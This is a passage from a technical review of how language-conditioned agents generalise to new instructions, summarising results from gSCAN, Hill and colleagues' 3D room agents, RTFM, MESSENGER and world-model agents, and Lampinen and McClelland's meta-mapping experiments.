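The network's accuracy dropped abruptly on sequences longer than those it had trained on, which had up to 15 actions. It got 95% of new sequences right within that limit, but 19% at 16 actions, under 2% at 17, and under 1% at 18 or more.

Ruis and colleagues also tried adding training examples made by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts. If "the cat sang", "the wug sang" and "the cat danced" are all good sentences, this method adds "the wug danced". It raised the score for red squares from 24% to 79%, because a program can exchange "circle" and "square" as long as it changes the grid to match. It did not improve the score for south-west targets, and the score for "pull" with "while spinning" fell to 12%. Exchanging "push" for "walk" changes what the agent must do along the whole route,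 so a method that assumes phrases are interchangeable helps little in such cases.

### What attention fixed

The Transformer's advantage came mostly from attention between the text and the grid. Attention lets one part of a network draw information from another by taking a weighted average of the items there. In earlier gSCAN models, the words could draw information from cells in the grid. Qiu and colleagues also let the cells draw information from the words, so what the network records about a circle can depend on whether the command contains "small". When they removed the attention between text and grid, the scores for yellow squares, red squares and small circles dropped to between 31% and 43%, while the score for familiar combinations fell only to 97%.

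This general-purpose design beat models built specifically for gSCAN. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (Gao, Huang and Mooney, 2020) introduced one of them, a network that compares every pair of objects in the grid and uses the command to determine which comparisons matter. This should help with relative words such as "small". The network averaged 87% on small circles and 80% on red squares, but both scores varied widely between training runs.

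Yet the Transformer did not improve on the old network in three of the tests. It never produced a correct route to the south-west or a correct "cautious" sequence, and it did no better on commands that combined "pull" with "while spinning". Qiu and colleagues then checked only where the agent ended up, regardless of its route. It stopped in the right cell 98% of the time in the "cautiously" test and 88% in the spinning test. In these two tests, it usually identified the right object and reached it but failed to move in the way the command described.

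The south-west failure is similar. The agent ended in the correct row or the correct column about 78% of the time, but never in both. An agent that starts facing east can reach a target to the south-west by turning left twice, walking west, turning left again and walking south. No training example required three left turns spread over a route like that. Ruis and colleagues had found that their own network also attended to the right cell, walked all the way west or south, and then failed to turn.

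So by 2021 a network could recombine words that pick out an object, such as colours, shapes and sizes, but not words that change how to act. It could push a heavy square, but it had already learned to push twice per cell from heavy circles and cylinders. Pulling while spinning requires a sequence that the network had never produced for any object. It had 66,229 training examples of "while spinning" and 68,700 of "pull", so its failure cannot be due to lack of practice with the separate words.

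*What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) criticises gSCAN for mainly testing whether a model can find the target, since the model can usually read the route off the grid once it has done so. This criticism fits the tests the Transformer solved, but it fits the three unsolved tests poorly, because in two of them the model usually found the target and still got the actions wrong.

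### Harder sentences and harder relations

The high scores also depended on very simple sentences. *ReaSCAN* (2021) keeps gSCAN's grid but adds relative clauses to the commands. The recurrent network from the original gSCAN experiments scored 94% on the simple commands, 61% on commands with one relative clause and 53% on commands with two, even though these tests did not withhold any combination from training. The object-comparing network from Gao, Huang and Mooney scored about 97% on all three. A low score on a complicated new instruction can therefore mean that the network never learned to handle complicated instructions.

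Qiu and colleagues created a harder task, with commands that locate one object relative to another, such as "a blue square north of a red circle". In one test, they trained the Transformer on "south", "west" and other directions but withheld "south west". It scored 50% with attention between text and grid, and 87% without it. When they withheld "north", it scored 59% with that attention and 86% without it.

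The same attention component had solved most of gSCAN. With attention, the Transformer did slightly better on directions from training, so it had probably fitted those directions too closely. Attention still helped elsewhere in the new task. When a yellow square was the target for the first time, the Transformer scored 50% with attention and 11% without. No version of the network did best on every test, so success with new colours and shapes is a poor guide to whether a design will handle new spatial relations.

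The Transformer needed a lot of data to learn such a small language. Its scores on most gSCAN tests fell sharply when Qiu and colleagues trained it on less than about 40% of the 360,000 examples, or some 144,000. A person who needed that many examples to learn four colours and three shapes would not seem to be learning systematically.

### An agent that learns by acting

The gSCAN networks learned by copying demonstrations and had to plan a whole route from one look at the grid. Hill and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent that chose each action from what it saw at that moment. Looking again after every step makes some new instructions easier. If the target was to the south-west, an agent that did this could walk west and would then see the target due south, a direction it had practised.

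Hill and colleagues deliberately kept the design plain, so that nobody could credit its success to special machinery for handling language:

1. A convolutional network, a standard design for images, turns the current view into a list of numbers.
2. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, reads the instruction word by word and reduces it to 128 numbers.
3. The agent joins the two lists. This is the extra-input route that Larochelle and colleagues described, with none of the gating that helped Chaplot's agent.
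4. A second LSTM receives the joined list and keeps a memory of the episode so far.
5. Its output gives a probability for each action, along with an estimate of the reward still to come. The training algorithm uses the estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

The lifting test is the full version of the vase example. The agent learned to find about 40 everyday objects in a 3D room and to lift about 30 of them, including a book, a mug and a pair of scissors. Most of the 12 objects it never lifted were toy vehicles, such as a helicopter and a bus, so they were not near copies of the ones it did lift. An object counted as found once the agent had looked at it for five time steps in a row, and as lifted once the agent had held it up for two seconds. The room contained two objects, and choosing the wrong one ended the episode without reward.

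The agent's accuracy on the held-out objects remained near-perfect in a variant where it had lifted every object during training. The training instructions for lifting gave only a colour, such as "lift a green object", while the test instructions named the object to lift. The agent had learned the names separately, from "find" instructions, and could use them with "lift".

The putting test required a longer chain of actions. The room now contained a bed, a tray and three smaller objects. The agent had to pick up the right object, carry it over the bed or tray as instructed, avoid obstacles such as the headboard, and let go gently. It practised lifting all the small objects but putting only about 20 of them on the bed or tray. When told to put one of ten others there, it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

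These results are impressive for such a plain network, but the simulation made them easier to achieve. A white box appeared around anything close enough to grab, and a vertical line below a held object showed where it would land. The movements needed to lift an object also hardly depended on its shape, whereas a robot's gripper has to grasp a mug and a pair of scissors quite differently. A lifting routine that worked for a mug also worked for a helicopter, so the test mostly checked whether the agent would apply the routine to the object in the instruction. Putting depended somewhat more on the object, because its shape affected whether it would catch on something, so the 90% score for putting is more informative than the lifting score. Still, the agent's success resembles gSCAN's heavy square, where a familiar routine also had to be applied to a new object.

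### Learning what "not" means

Hill and colleagues also looked for a word that the same agent would fail to generalise, and found one in "not". The agent was placed in a room with two objects. When told to "find a box", it earned a reward for going to the box, and when told to "find not a box", it earned a reward for going to the other object. It trained on positive instructions with every noun, but on negative instructions with only some of them. The test used "not" with the remaining nouns, such as "teddy" and "cushion".

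| Nouns trained with "not" | Accuracy on those nouns | Accuracy on held-out nouns |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Guessing between the two objects would give an accuracy of about 0.50. An agent that scores below that is using the instruction but doing the opposite of what it says. When told to find something that was not a teddy, the agent was more likely to go to the teddy than to the correct object. It had recognised the noun and gone to the object it named, as instructions containing that noun had always required in training.

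Hill and colleagues suspect that an agent trained on negated instructions with six nouns may have learned "not a book" as a label for the other five objects, and "not a candle" as a label for a slightly different five, instead of learning negation. That reading earns full reward in training but is useless for "not a teddy", because the teddy was never among those objects. The agent had learned only to approach the teddy when an instruction named it. Tasks that reverse the roles of two familiar colours create the same conflict between the instruction and a practised response.

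With 100 nouns, memorising a separate list for each would be much harder, and a general rule would be more useful. The generalisation gap shrank from 60 percentage points to 13, partly because accuracy on the trained nouns fell. The agent still got more than one in five of the new negative instructions wrong. The three scores come without any measure of how much individual agents varied, so the exact figure of 0.40 is not very reliable, but a rise from 0.40 to 0.78 is hard to attribute to chance.

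### More kinds of word, or just more data?

Increasing the number of nouns from 6 to 100 also exposed the agent to different kinds of objects, because the largest set added furniture and household appliances. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, separated variety from quantity in a setting where they could control both.

They returned to SCAN's "jump" test and added invented verbs to the training commands, such as "qwert", which behaved just like "walk" and "run". They kept the total amount of training text roughly constant, so each additional verb left fewer examples for the others. With few verbs, their Transformers translated the longer "jump" commands correctly about 0 to 3% of the time. Adding ten invented verbs made little difference. With 90, accuracy reached 93% in the best-controlled comparison, although "jump"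 still appeared in training only as a one-word command.

The same held for sentence patterns. Moisio and colleagues showed the network "opposite" in a single short command, then tested it on longer commands containing the word. Accuracy rose as they added other invented patterns to the training set. In a separate test based on English sentences, adding 60% more sentences of the kinds already in the training set left accuracy at about 2%. Adding new kinds of noun phrase instead, such as ones with adjectives or relative clauses, raised it in steps to 92%.

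Variety helped most when it was the same type as the thing being tested. When the text already included 90 invented verbs, adding 90 new sentence patterns lowered accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%, because the fixed amount of text now had to cover too much. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) reports, from another modified version of SCAN, that spreading the training examples more evenly can make up for having fewer of the possible combinations.

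Moisio and colleagues trained 14 networks on each of 120 training sets, so this evidence is statistically much stronger than anything from the 3D room, but their networks only translate text. The results suggest an explanation for the failures on gSCAN, which has three verbs and four adverbs. Training that pairs "while spinning" only with "walk" and "push" gives a network little evidence that the phrase applies to any verb. Training with 50 verbs might solve the problem. Qiu and colleagues varied the vocabulary only by making it smaller, and the network then needed more than 80% of the reduced training set to do well.

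### Does a richer world help?

The boldest claim in Hill's study is that agents generalise better when they learn in realistic surroundings. To test it, Hill and colleagues built the putting task twice, once in the 3D room and once on a flat grid of nine by nine squares that the agent saw from above. On the grid, the agent picked up an object by walking onto its square and put it down by walking onto the bed. In both worlds there were ten objects. The agent practised lifting all ten but putting only three, and then had to put the other seven on the bed. Five agents trained in each world:

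| World | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on held-out objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, seen from a fixed point | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Grid, with the view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 3D room | 0.99 | 0.63 |

The most informative result is in the middle row. Hill and colleagues had noticed that an agent in the 3D room always sees the world from its own position, so they gave the grid agent a view that scrolled to keep it centred. Training became harder, but accuracy on the held-out objects rose by 20 points. With the centred view, a bed two squares to the agent's left always appears in the same place in the image, so whatever the agent learns about approaching a bed applies everywhere in the grid. In a fixed view, the same situation produces a different image for each square the agent might be standing on.

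Hill and colleagues tested two other possible explanations. The scrolling view showed only part of the room, which might have forced the agent to build a better memory, but accuracy was 0.64 even with a centred view large enough to show everything. On the fixed grid, the agent disappeared beneath whatever it was carrying, so it might have lost track of itself. Making it visible behind the object didn't help, and accuracy was 0.38.

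These results suggest that the 3D room helped mainly because the view moved with the agent, rather than because the room was realistic. With a moving view, agents did almost as well on a flat grid of simple shapes, and the remaining three-point gap is much smaller than the usual difference between two agents trained in the same way. The size of the training vocabulary mattered at least as much as the choice of world. In the 3D room, accuracy was over 90% when the agent had practised placing about 20 objects and 63% when it had practised with three, though the two versions of the task were not quite identical.

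Each condition also had only five agents, and the benefit of the centred view is only just statistically significant. The control with the larger view makes the benefit more believable, because it is in effect a second group of agents with the same result. In another comparison, agents finding objects with new pairings of colour and shape scored 0.97 in a 3D world and 0.91 on a grid. With so few agents, that difference could easily be chance.

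Hill and colleagues also proposed that agents benefit from seeing objects from many angles as they move. They trained a classifier, with the same network as the agent except for the final layer, to look at a single image of two objects and answer "left" or "right" to an instruction like "find a red ball". On new pairings of colour and shape, the classifier scored 0.80 and the agent scored 1.00, a difference that was consistent across the five runs. But the agent could also walk closer to the objects during the test, while the classifier had to judge from one distant image, and the classifier made more mistakes than the agent even in training. So some of the difference probably reflects the agent's better view when choosing. Isolating the effect of varied views in training would require testing both on the same still images.

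### How much of this is due to language?

Instructions like "find a red ball" use separate words for colour and shape, which may be why agents recombine colours and shapes correctly. Hill and colleagues tested this with a grid task that an agent can perform with or without instructions. The grid held four objects of one kind and four of another, for example red squares and red circles. The agent earned a point for each object of the correct kind it collected, and the episode ended when it collected a wrong one.

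One group of agents received the name of the correct kind. The other group received no language and had to guess, but after one correct guess they could keep choosing that kind. Both groups trained on half of the possible colour-shape pairings and were tested on the other half. To make the comparison fair, Hill and colleagues counted only episodes in which the agent's first choice was correct.

The agents without language did somewhat worse on the new pairings, but they were also worse on the old ones by a similar amount, and the difference nearly vanished with more training. Both groups did far better than chance. Language therefore can't be the only reason agents can handle new pairings of colour and shape. Hill and colleagues suggest only that it may not play a significant part.

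Even that suggestion covers only a limited kind of generalisation. An agent that has just earned a point for a red square can finish the task by collecting everything that looks the same, without representing "red" and "square" as separate properties. The test also could not be repeated for "not", because an agent without language receives no negative instructions.

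## Can an agent use a written description of a game's rules?

The instructions in the experiments so far told the agent what to do. People can also describe how the world works and leave the agent to find the right actions. Suppose an agent plays a courier game, in which it has to collect a message and deliver it without touching an enemy. Each new game comes with a short manual:

> The wolf is coming towards you, and it is deadly. The crow has the message, but it keeps flying away. The message belongs at the well, which never moves.

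None of these sentences is a command. To get from the manual to its actions, the agent has to take several steps:

1. It matches each sentence to something on the screen.
2. The crow has the message, so the agent goes to the crow first. Arriving at the well without the message would lose the game.
3. The crow flees, so the agent has to cut it off or corner it.
4. The wolf chases, so the agent has to keep away from it throughout.
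5. Once it has the message, the agent goes to the well.

If the wolf has the message and the crow is deadly in the next manual, the opening screen may look the same, but the agent should now let the wolf come to it.

In Kirk's framework, an instruction shows the agent what earns reward. A manual like this one also shows how the world changes from one moment to the next. The policy still has the form π(a | o, l), but *l* is now the whole manual instead of a sentence.

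### Early agents that read manuals

In *Learning to win by reading manuals in a Monte-Carlo framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2011) built a player for the strategy game Civilization II that used the official manual. It chose moves by Monte-Carlo search, which tries out moves in simulated games, and learned which passages of the manual applied to the current situation. It won over 78% of its games against the game's built-in opponent, and using the manual improved its results by 27 percentage points. But the rules of Civilization II stay the same, so this doesn't show that an agent can adapt to rules it has never played under.

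*RTFM* ("Read to Fight Monsters"; Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) generates new rules for every game, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising them. The agent receives a goal, such as "Defeat the Order of the Forest", and a document that lists the rules in random order. The room might contain a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer. According to the document, goblins belong to the Order of the Forest, and fanatical weapons defeat fire monsters. So the agent has to pick up the sword and attack the goblin. It loses if it fights the bat or attacks the goblin with the hammer. The test games match monsters, teams, weapons and elements in ways that never occurred in training.

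Their network, txt2π, extends the gating in Chaplot's agent to both directions, so it also uses what it observes of the room to adjust the features it extracts from the text. In the simplest version of the game, txt2π won 83% of games with unseen rules. A network with gating in only one direction won 49%, about the same as an agent that picks up a random weapon and attacks the right monster.

The full version has a larger room, moving monsters, several monsters in each team and more varied sentences. After a curriculum of easier versions, txt2π won 61% of games with rules it had seen in training and 43% of games with new rules. Human players solve the full game consistently.

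### Matching each sentence to the right thing

RTFM made reading easier by putting words in the squares of the room. The agent found "goblin" both in the room and in the document, so it never had to learn what a goblin looks like. In *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021) removed this help in MESSENGER, a game that works like the example with the wolf and the crow.

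MESSENGER takes place on a ten-by-ten grid with twelve kinds of entity, including a dog, a queen and an airplane. The agent sees each kind as an arbitrary symbol. In a basic game, one entity is the enemy, one has the message and one is the goal. Each entity chases the agent, flees from it or stays still. The agent earns 0.5 points for getting the message and another point for delivering it to the goal. It loses a point if it touches the enemy or reaches the goal without the message. Paid workers wrote 5,316 descriptions for the manuals, in which they called the airplane a "jet", an "airliner" or a "flying machine".

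Every manual mentions an enemy, a message and a goal, so these words alone don't distinguish one game from another. An agent has to track which name appears in the same sentence as each role. One network that Hanjie and colleagues tested averaged all the sentences together, which makes these pairings hard to recover. It won 7% of test games in the easiest stage, about as many as an agent that moves at random.

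Their own network, EMMA, keeps the sentences apart:

1. From each sentence *i*, it computes a key *k*, which mostly reflects the entity's name, and a value *v*, which mostly reflects its role.
2. From each symbol *e* on the grid, it computes a query *q*.
3. It compares the query with every key and uses attention to combine the values, so the best-matching sentence counts most:

   x_e = Σ γ_i v_i, where γ = softmax(q_e · k_i / √d)

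Here *d* is the length of the vectors, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1.
4. It replaces the symbol on the grid with x_e.

The part of the network that chooses actions therefore works with "an enemy here, the message there" rather than with a dog and a queen, so what it learns about avoiding one enemy applies to every enemy.

Memorising is useless in this benchmark because roles change from game to game, so two identical screens can call for different actions. If the queen is the goal in a test game, she was never the goal in training, and whichever entity has the message never had it in training either. An agent that has learned which entities tend to be goals will go to the wrong one.

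Hanjie and colleagues also made it harder for an agent to learn names by counting which words and symbols occur together. In training, the mage, the orb and the sword only ever appear together, so each name occurs equally often with each of the three symbols. The agent can match names to symbols only by touching the objects and seeing what reward it gets.

An agent can do well in training by memorising and still fail on new games. In games with moving entities, txt2π won 94% of training games but 0.3% of test games, while EMMA won 95% and 85%. Like Hill's agent, EMMA was less reliable with negation. When some manuals contained sentences like "the mage is not the message", its win rate on such test games averaged 59% and varied greatly between training runs.

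EMMA mostly failed in the hardest stage, which adds entities that look alike. For example, a game may have two mages, one fleeing and one chasing, and the manual makes the fleeing one the goal and the chasing one an enemy. EMMA won 10% of the test games in this stage. A version that was given the correct matches between sentences and entities won 80%, so the main difficulty was using movement to tell which sentence described which entity.

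*Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) addressed the false links between entities and roles that agents learn in training. Peng's team penalised their network for keeping information about an entity's identity in the representation it uses to choose actions. Ideally, a dog and a queen then have the same representation whenever both are enemies. Their agent won 76% of test games with moving entities, while EMMA won 45% when it trained on that kind of game without the easier stage first. With look-alikes, Peng's agent won 32%.

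### Predicting what will happen

All these MESSENGER agents learn what a manual means from rewards, which are rare. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, so it can learn from every step of a game. In *Language-Guided World Models*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained world models that read MESSENGER manuals. They argue that using language to change an agent's world model would also make the agent easier to control. For example, telling a robot that the floor is slippery can change its world model, and that can affect how it handles every object in the room.

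Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, built an agent called LED-WM on DreamerV3, a general method for training agents with world models. At each step, LED-WM first measures how every entity is moving relative to the agent:

movement = (direction from agent to entity) · (direction of the entity's last move)

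Both directions are vectors of length 1, so the result is 1 for an entity moving straight away from the agent and −1 for one moving straight towards it. The network combines the record of these numbers with the entity's symbol to form a query, then uses the query to find the matching sentence, much as EMMA does. EMMA's queries contain only the symbol, however, so they are the same for two mages.

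The network then compresses the grid and its memory of the game into an internal state. It uses this state and the agent's action to predict the next internal state, the reward, and whether the game will continue. Given the manual about the wolf, a good model predicts that the agent will lose a point and the game will end if the agent touches the wolf. The network does not predict what the next screen will look like, because Nguyen and Lee removed that part of DreamerV3 after finding that it made the policy generalise worse.

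The agent plays training games, and the world model learns from the recorded episodes. The world model then generates imagined games, in which the policy practises by reinforcement learning. The improved policy plays more training games, and the cycle repeats. In a test game, the policy acts on the new manual immediately, without searching through possible futures.

### Which kinds of novelty are hardest?

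Zhang and colleagues created a version of the game, MESSENGER-WM, with three sets of test games. In the first column of the table, the three entities never appeared together in training, but each keeps a familiar role and movement. In the second, they did appear together, but each has a new role, a new movement or both. The third combines these changes. The table gives average scores, and a perfect game earns 1.5:

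| Agent | New combinations of entities | New roles or movements | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model without the manual | 0.75 | −0.41 | −0.21 |
| Standard Transformer world model | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Zhang and colleagues' world model | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| LED-WM | 1.31 | 1.15 | 1.16 |

The top row is a baseline whose world model never received the manual. With this model, the agent still earned half the maximum score on new combinations of entities, because every entity behaved as it had in training. Such combinations therefore barely test reading. When roles or movements changed, predictions based on training led to negative scores. In one game, the model predicted that a whale carrying the message was an enemy.

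LED-WM's high scores in the other two columns are therefore much better evidence that it uses the manual. The comparison between agents is less exact. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each test game inside the world model, with an expert suggesting actions, and tested 30 games per column. Nguyen and Lee used no expert and tested 1,000.

The original MESSENGER games show where LED-WM fails. These are the percentages of test games won:

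| Agent | Nothing moves | Familiar mix of movements | New mixes of movements | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| txt2π | 3 | not tested | 0.3 | 3 |
| EMMA, trained on easier stages first | 85 | not tested | 85 | 10 |
| Peng and colleagues' agent | 88 | not tested | 76 | 32 |
| LED-WM | 100 | 97 | 52 | 35 |

Nguyen and Lee list scores of 88, 95 and 22 for EMMA, but these match its scores on training games. Dynalang, an earlier world-model agent with no separate step for matching sentences to entities, won almost no test games when Nguyen and Lee trained it.

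LED-WM won every game in which nothing moves, even though those games include new wording, new combinations of entities and new roles. New wording probably causes little trouble because LED-WM reads the manual through T5, a pretrained language model. EMMA, which also used a pretrained model, won 75% of games with moving entities when the manual contained only unfamiliar synonyms.

New mixes of movements are the hardest kind of novelty for LED-WM. In every training game, one entity chased, one fled and one stayed still. LED-WM won 97% of test games that kept to this pattern, but 52% when the games could include other mixes, such as three chasers. Nguyen and Lee suspect that LED-WM needs a safeguard against false links like the one in Peng's agent. Its use of movement may also have hurt it. Movement was usually enough to identify the right sentence in training, so the network may have learned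 to rely less on names, but movement can't distinguish three chasers. EMMA, which matched by name alone, won 85% of these games, though it had 64 steps per game and LED-WM had 32.

LED-WM performed much better on new mixes in MESSENGER-WM, where the training games contained several mixes. So its weakness may be generalising from a single pattern, which fits Moisio's finding that variety in training matters more than quantity.

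Agents score lowest on the look-alike games, but only partly because the games are new to them. Even on look-alike games used in training, Peng's agent won 43% and EMMA won 22%. Nguyen and Lee let LED-WM's policy practise in imagined versions of each test game before playing it. On the look-alikes, this raised the average score only from −0.11 to −0.01, which is within the variation between training runs.

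### Reading one sentence at a time

*Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) returned to RTFM with an agent that uses one sentence of the document at a time. One policy selects the most relevant sentence every ten steps, and another chooses actions using that sentence, the goal and the current view of the room. With one monster and simple sentences in a fixed order, the agent won 99% of games. With more natural sentences in shuffled order, it won 79%, compared with 63% for Reader, an earlier agent that plans ahead with a world model.

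A second monster made the game much harder. The new agent won 60% of games when the description used simple sentences and 29% when it used natural sentences in shuffled order. With the natural, shuffled sentences, Reader won 24%, as did a version of txt2π with 100 times as much training. An agent that chose its weapon and opponent at random would win roughly a quarter of games. A planner with a perfect simulator of the game won 83%, so most of these games were winnable.

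## Why can a clear description fail when the new task reverses an old one?

In MESSENGER, entities changed roles from one training game to the next, so no single way of treating the queen always worked. Training can instead reward the same response every time, and a new instruction can then require the opposite. Lampinen and McClelland (2020) tested this case in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*. Their agent did far worse than chance, even though the instructions were short, unambiguous and made entirely of familiar words.

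### Twenty games, two of them held out

The agent moves around a room of six by six squares that contains eight objects in two colours, one good and one bad. In the pick-up game, the agent collects an object by walking onto its square. In the push-off game, it pushes objects over the edge of the room. Each good object adds a point to the score and each bad one subtracts one. The game ends after four objects or 150 steps.

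The ten colours come in five fixed pairs, so red appears only with blue. The shapes of the objects show which game it is, but the agent can learn which colour is good only from the instruction. "Pick up, red, blue, first" means that red, the first colour named, is good. "Pick up, red, blue, second" means that blue is good.

The agent trained on 18 of 20 tasks, which combined two games, five colour pairs and two choices of which colour in the pair was good. Lampinen and McClelland held out the two tasks, one in the pick-up game and one in the push-off game, in which blue is good and red is bad. During training, the agent had seen "second" with each of the other four pairs in both games, and "red" and "blue" together with "first".

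Scores are percentages of a perfect player's reward, so collecting only bad objects gives −100%. After mastering the training tasks, the agent scored −92.8% on the held-out pick-up game and −79.7% on the held-out push-off game. If a perfect game earns four points, at least 96% of the objects it picked up in the pick-up game were red. The agent could clearly play and tell the colours apart, but it went for the wrong colour.

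### Two rules that fit the same training

At least two rules explain everything that happened in training. Under the position rule, the colour in the named position is good. The red rule is the same, except that when the choice is between red and blue, red is always good.

| Instruction | Position rule | Red rule | Colour that earns points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, yellow, first | Green | Green | Green |
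| Green, yellow, second | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Red, blue, first | Red | Red | Red |
| Red, blue, second (held out) | Blue | Red | Blue |

The position rule and the red rule agree on all 18 training tasks, so an agent earns full reward with either, and more practice on those tasks can't correct an agent that has learned the red rule. The rules disagree only on the held-out tasks, where the position rule earns 100% and the red rule earns −100%. The agent's scores on those tasks are close to −100%, as they would be if it had learned the red rule.

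The red rule may be the easier one for the network to learn, although people would find it strange because it needs an exception. In training, red was good whenever it was on the screen, so the agent could learn to approach red from the picture alone and use the instruction only for the other eight colours.

Hill's agent faced a similar conflict with "not a teddy", but it scored only 10 points below chance, so the habit affected it much less than it affected Lampinen and McClelland's agent.

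### Why would a network learn the red rule?

Learning algorithms generally produce similar outputs for similar inputs. The instruction "pick up, red, blue, second" differs by one word from "pick up, red, blue, first", and both come with a screen of red and blue objects. The instruction has less in common with "pick up, green, yellow, second", whose screen shows different colours. A network that relies on overall similarity will therefore approach red, as it did in the most similar training task.

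Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, give a mathematical account of this kind of failure. They study kernel models, which are simplified stand-ins for neural networks that respond to a new input according to its similarity to each training input. In one of their tasks, a cue determines which of two features decides the answer, much as "first" or "second" determines which colour is good. The test uses pairs of features that never occurred together in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the model's response to such an input must be a sum of this form:

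response = f(cue) + f(feature 1) + f(feature 2) + f(cue, feature 1) + f(cue, feature 2)

Each term is a value the model learned for one component or for a combination of components that appeared in training. The two features together have no term because their combination is new.

A sum like this can express the correct rule if the model relies on the last two terms, so that each feature counts only when the cue makes it relevant. But if a feature predicted the answer in training, the model may give it a value of its own, whatever the cue. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this shortcut bias. They also find that models partly memorise their training examples even when they have learned the right rule, which distorts their responses to new inputs. Several kinds of deep network behaved as the theory predicts on tasks of this type. The theory does not cover the colour games themselves, but "red" was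 an easy shortcut there because it gave the right answer in every red-blue game in training.

The agent's scores during training suggest that the habit took over gradually. Very early on, the agent scored slightly above zero on the held-out tasks, but its score fell below chance as it mastered the training tasks.

### Changing a task the agent already knows

Lampinen and McClelland (2019), in *Zero-shot task adaptation by homoiconic meta-mapping*, criticised building each new task representation from a description alone, because the agent then discards much of what it knows about related tasks. People who can play a game to win can usually try to lose it at the first attempt, since they only have to change their aim. Lampinen and McClelland proposed that an agent should learn the change itself, such as "try to lose", and apply this learned change, which they call a meta-mapping, to tasks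 it already knows.

In the colour games, the change is "switch colours". The agent handles the held-out pick-up game as follows:

1. A recurrent network reads "pick up, red, blue, first", a familiar task, and turns it into a task representation, a vector of 512 numbers.
2. The same network reads "switch colours" and turns that into another vector of 512 numbers.
3. A hypernetwork, which is a network that sets the weights of another network, uses the "switch colours" vector to set the weights of a small task network.
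4. The task network takes in the representation of the familiar task and produces a new one:

   z_new = T_switch(z_red good)

5. The hypernetwork uses z_new to set the task network's weights again, this time for playing.
6. The task network now processes features of the image, and its output gives an estimate of the future reward for each of the four possible moves. The agent favours moves with high estimates.

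For a familiar task, the agent skips the switch and gives the representation from step 1 directly to the hypernetwork. Larochelle and colleagues described this route, in which a description generates the model.

The agent learns the switch from the four colour pairs it has played both ways. For instance, the task network transforms the representation of "pick up, green, yellow, first", and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance between the result and the representation of "pick up, green, yellow, second". This practice alternates with ordinary play. The agent never practises the switch on red and blue.

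The agent can also do all this without language. It infers a task representation from recorded moves and their rewards, and the switch from pairs of tasks, one from before the change and one from after. The test is still zero-shot because none of the recordings come from the held-out games.

Oh's analogy objective also used relationships between tasks, but under it, changing the object shifted the task vector by a roughly fixed amount. Lampinen and McClelland prove that adding fixed vectors can't represent every change they were interested in. Adding 1 to *x* and then doubling gives 2*x* + 2, while doubling first gives 2*x* + 1, but vectors add up to the same total in either order. Lampinen and McClelland's task network can learn changes whose order matters. In a separate experiment with polynomials, it scored 89% when it applied familiar changes to new polynomials, and 86% with changes it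 had not been trained on.

### What the switch achieved

These are the average scores on the held-out colour games, as percentages of the best possible reward:

| How the agent received the new task | Pick up | Push off |
|---|---|---|
| Description alone | −92.8 | −79.7 |
| Description alone, after training that included the switch | −79.6 | −61.0 |
| Switch, from language | 69.2 | 74.9 |
| Switch, from examples | 88.0 | 71.7 |

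The second row shows that practising the switch did little to help the agent follow the new description directly. To succeed, it had to apply the switch during the test.

That result partly reflects a technical limitation. Because their processors had limited memory, Lampinen and McClelland did not let practice on the switch alter how the agent turned descriptions into task representations. Oh's objective did change task representations and made the agent succeed on nearly all held-out pairs, although most of those pairs did not reverse anything the agent had practised. An agent might therefore learn to follow reversed descriptions directly if practice on relationships could change the part of the network that processes descriptions.

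Lampinen and McClelland suggest that a meta-mapping works well because it captures exactly what is systematic about the relationship between tasks. Having no habit to overcome probably also helps the agent apply the switch. In training, every instruction that named red and blue meant approaching red. But "switch colours" always meant exchanging good and bad, and no training example made red and blue an exception.

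The switch also worked on a property that it had never changed in training. In another experiment, the good objects differed from the bad ones in either colour or shape. The agent practised the switch only on colours, and in training T-shaped objects were always good and triangles always bad. In the test, triangles became good. The agent averaged 68% with the switch from language and 64% with the switch from examples. With the description alone it averaged 18%, which was not reliably better than chance but far above the −93% and −80% in the original games. The reason for this improvement is unclear, because this version had 24 training tasks instead of 18 and differed in other ways too.

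### Losing at cards and recognising shapes

Lampinen and McClelland ran the same comparison on two other problems, and description alone was less harmful in both. One was a set of five simple card games in which the player receives two cards and bets nothing, one or two. Each game has eight versions, made by combining three changes, one of which is to try to lose. The network trained on 36 of the 40 versions, all except the four losing versions of a game similar to poker.

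When the network had to lose at the poker-like game, it earned 2% of the best possible amount with a description alone and 85% with the "lose" meta-mapping. A network that kept playing to win would have scored below zero, so the description must have had some effect, but not enough to reverse the strategy. People who learned the game and were then told to lose earned 64% on average, the same as when they were trying to win.

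The other problem was recognising visual concepts. The network received an image of a coloured shape and had to output whether the shape fitted a description such as "red and triangle". Here, the description alone worked about as well as a meta-mapping such as "switch red to blue".

Lampinen and McClelland offer two explanations. First, each held-out concept had a close relative in training, so a network tested on "blue and circle" might have been trained on "blue and triangle". Second, no training task contradicted the new one. The colour games taught the agent to avoid blue objects, whereas learning to recognise red circles does not teach a network that blue circles are wrong. When the researchers chose the training concepts at random, so that some test concepts had no close relative, the meta-mapping's advantage was somewhat larger. Closeness therefore matters, but the contradiction is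 probably the main reason the colour games went so badly.

### How strong is this evidence?

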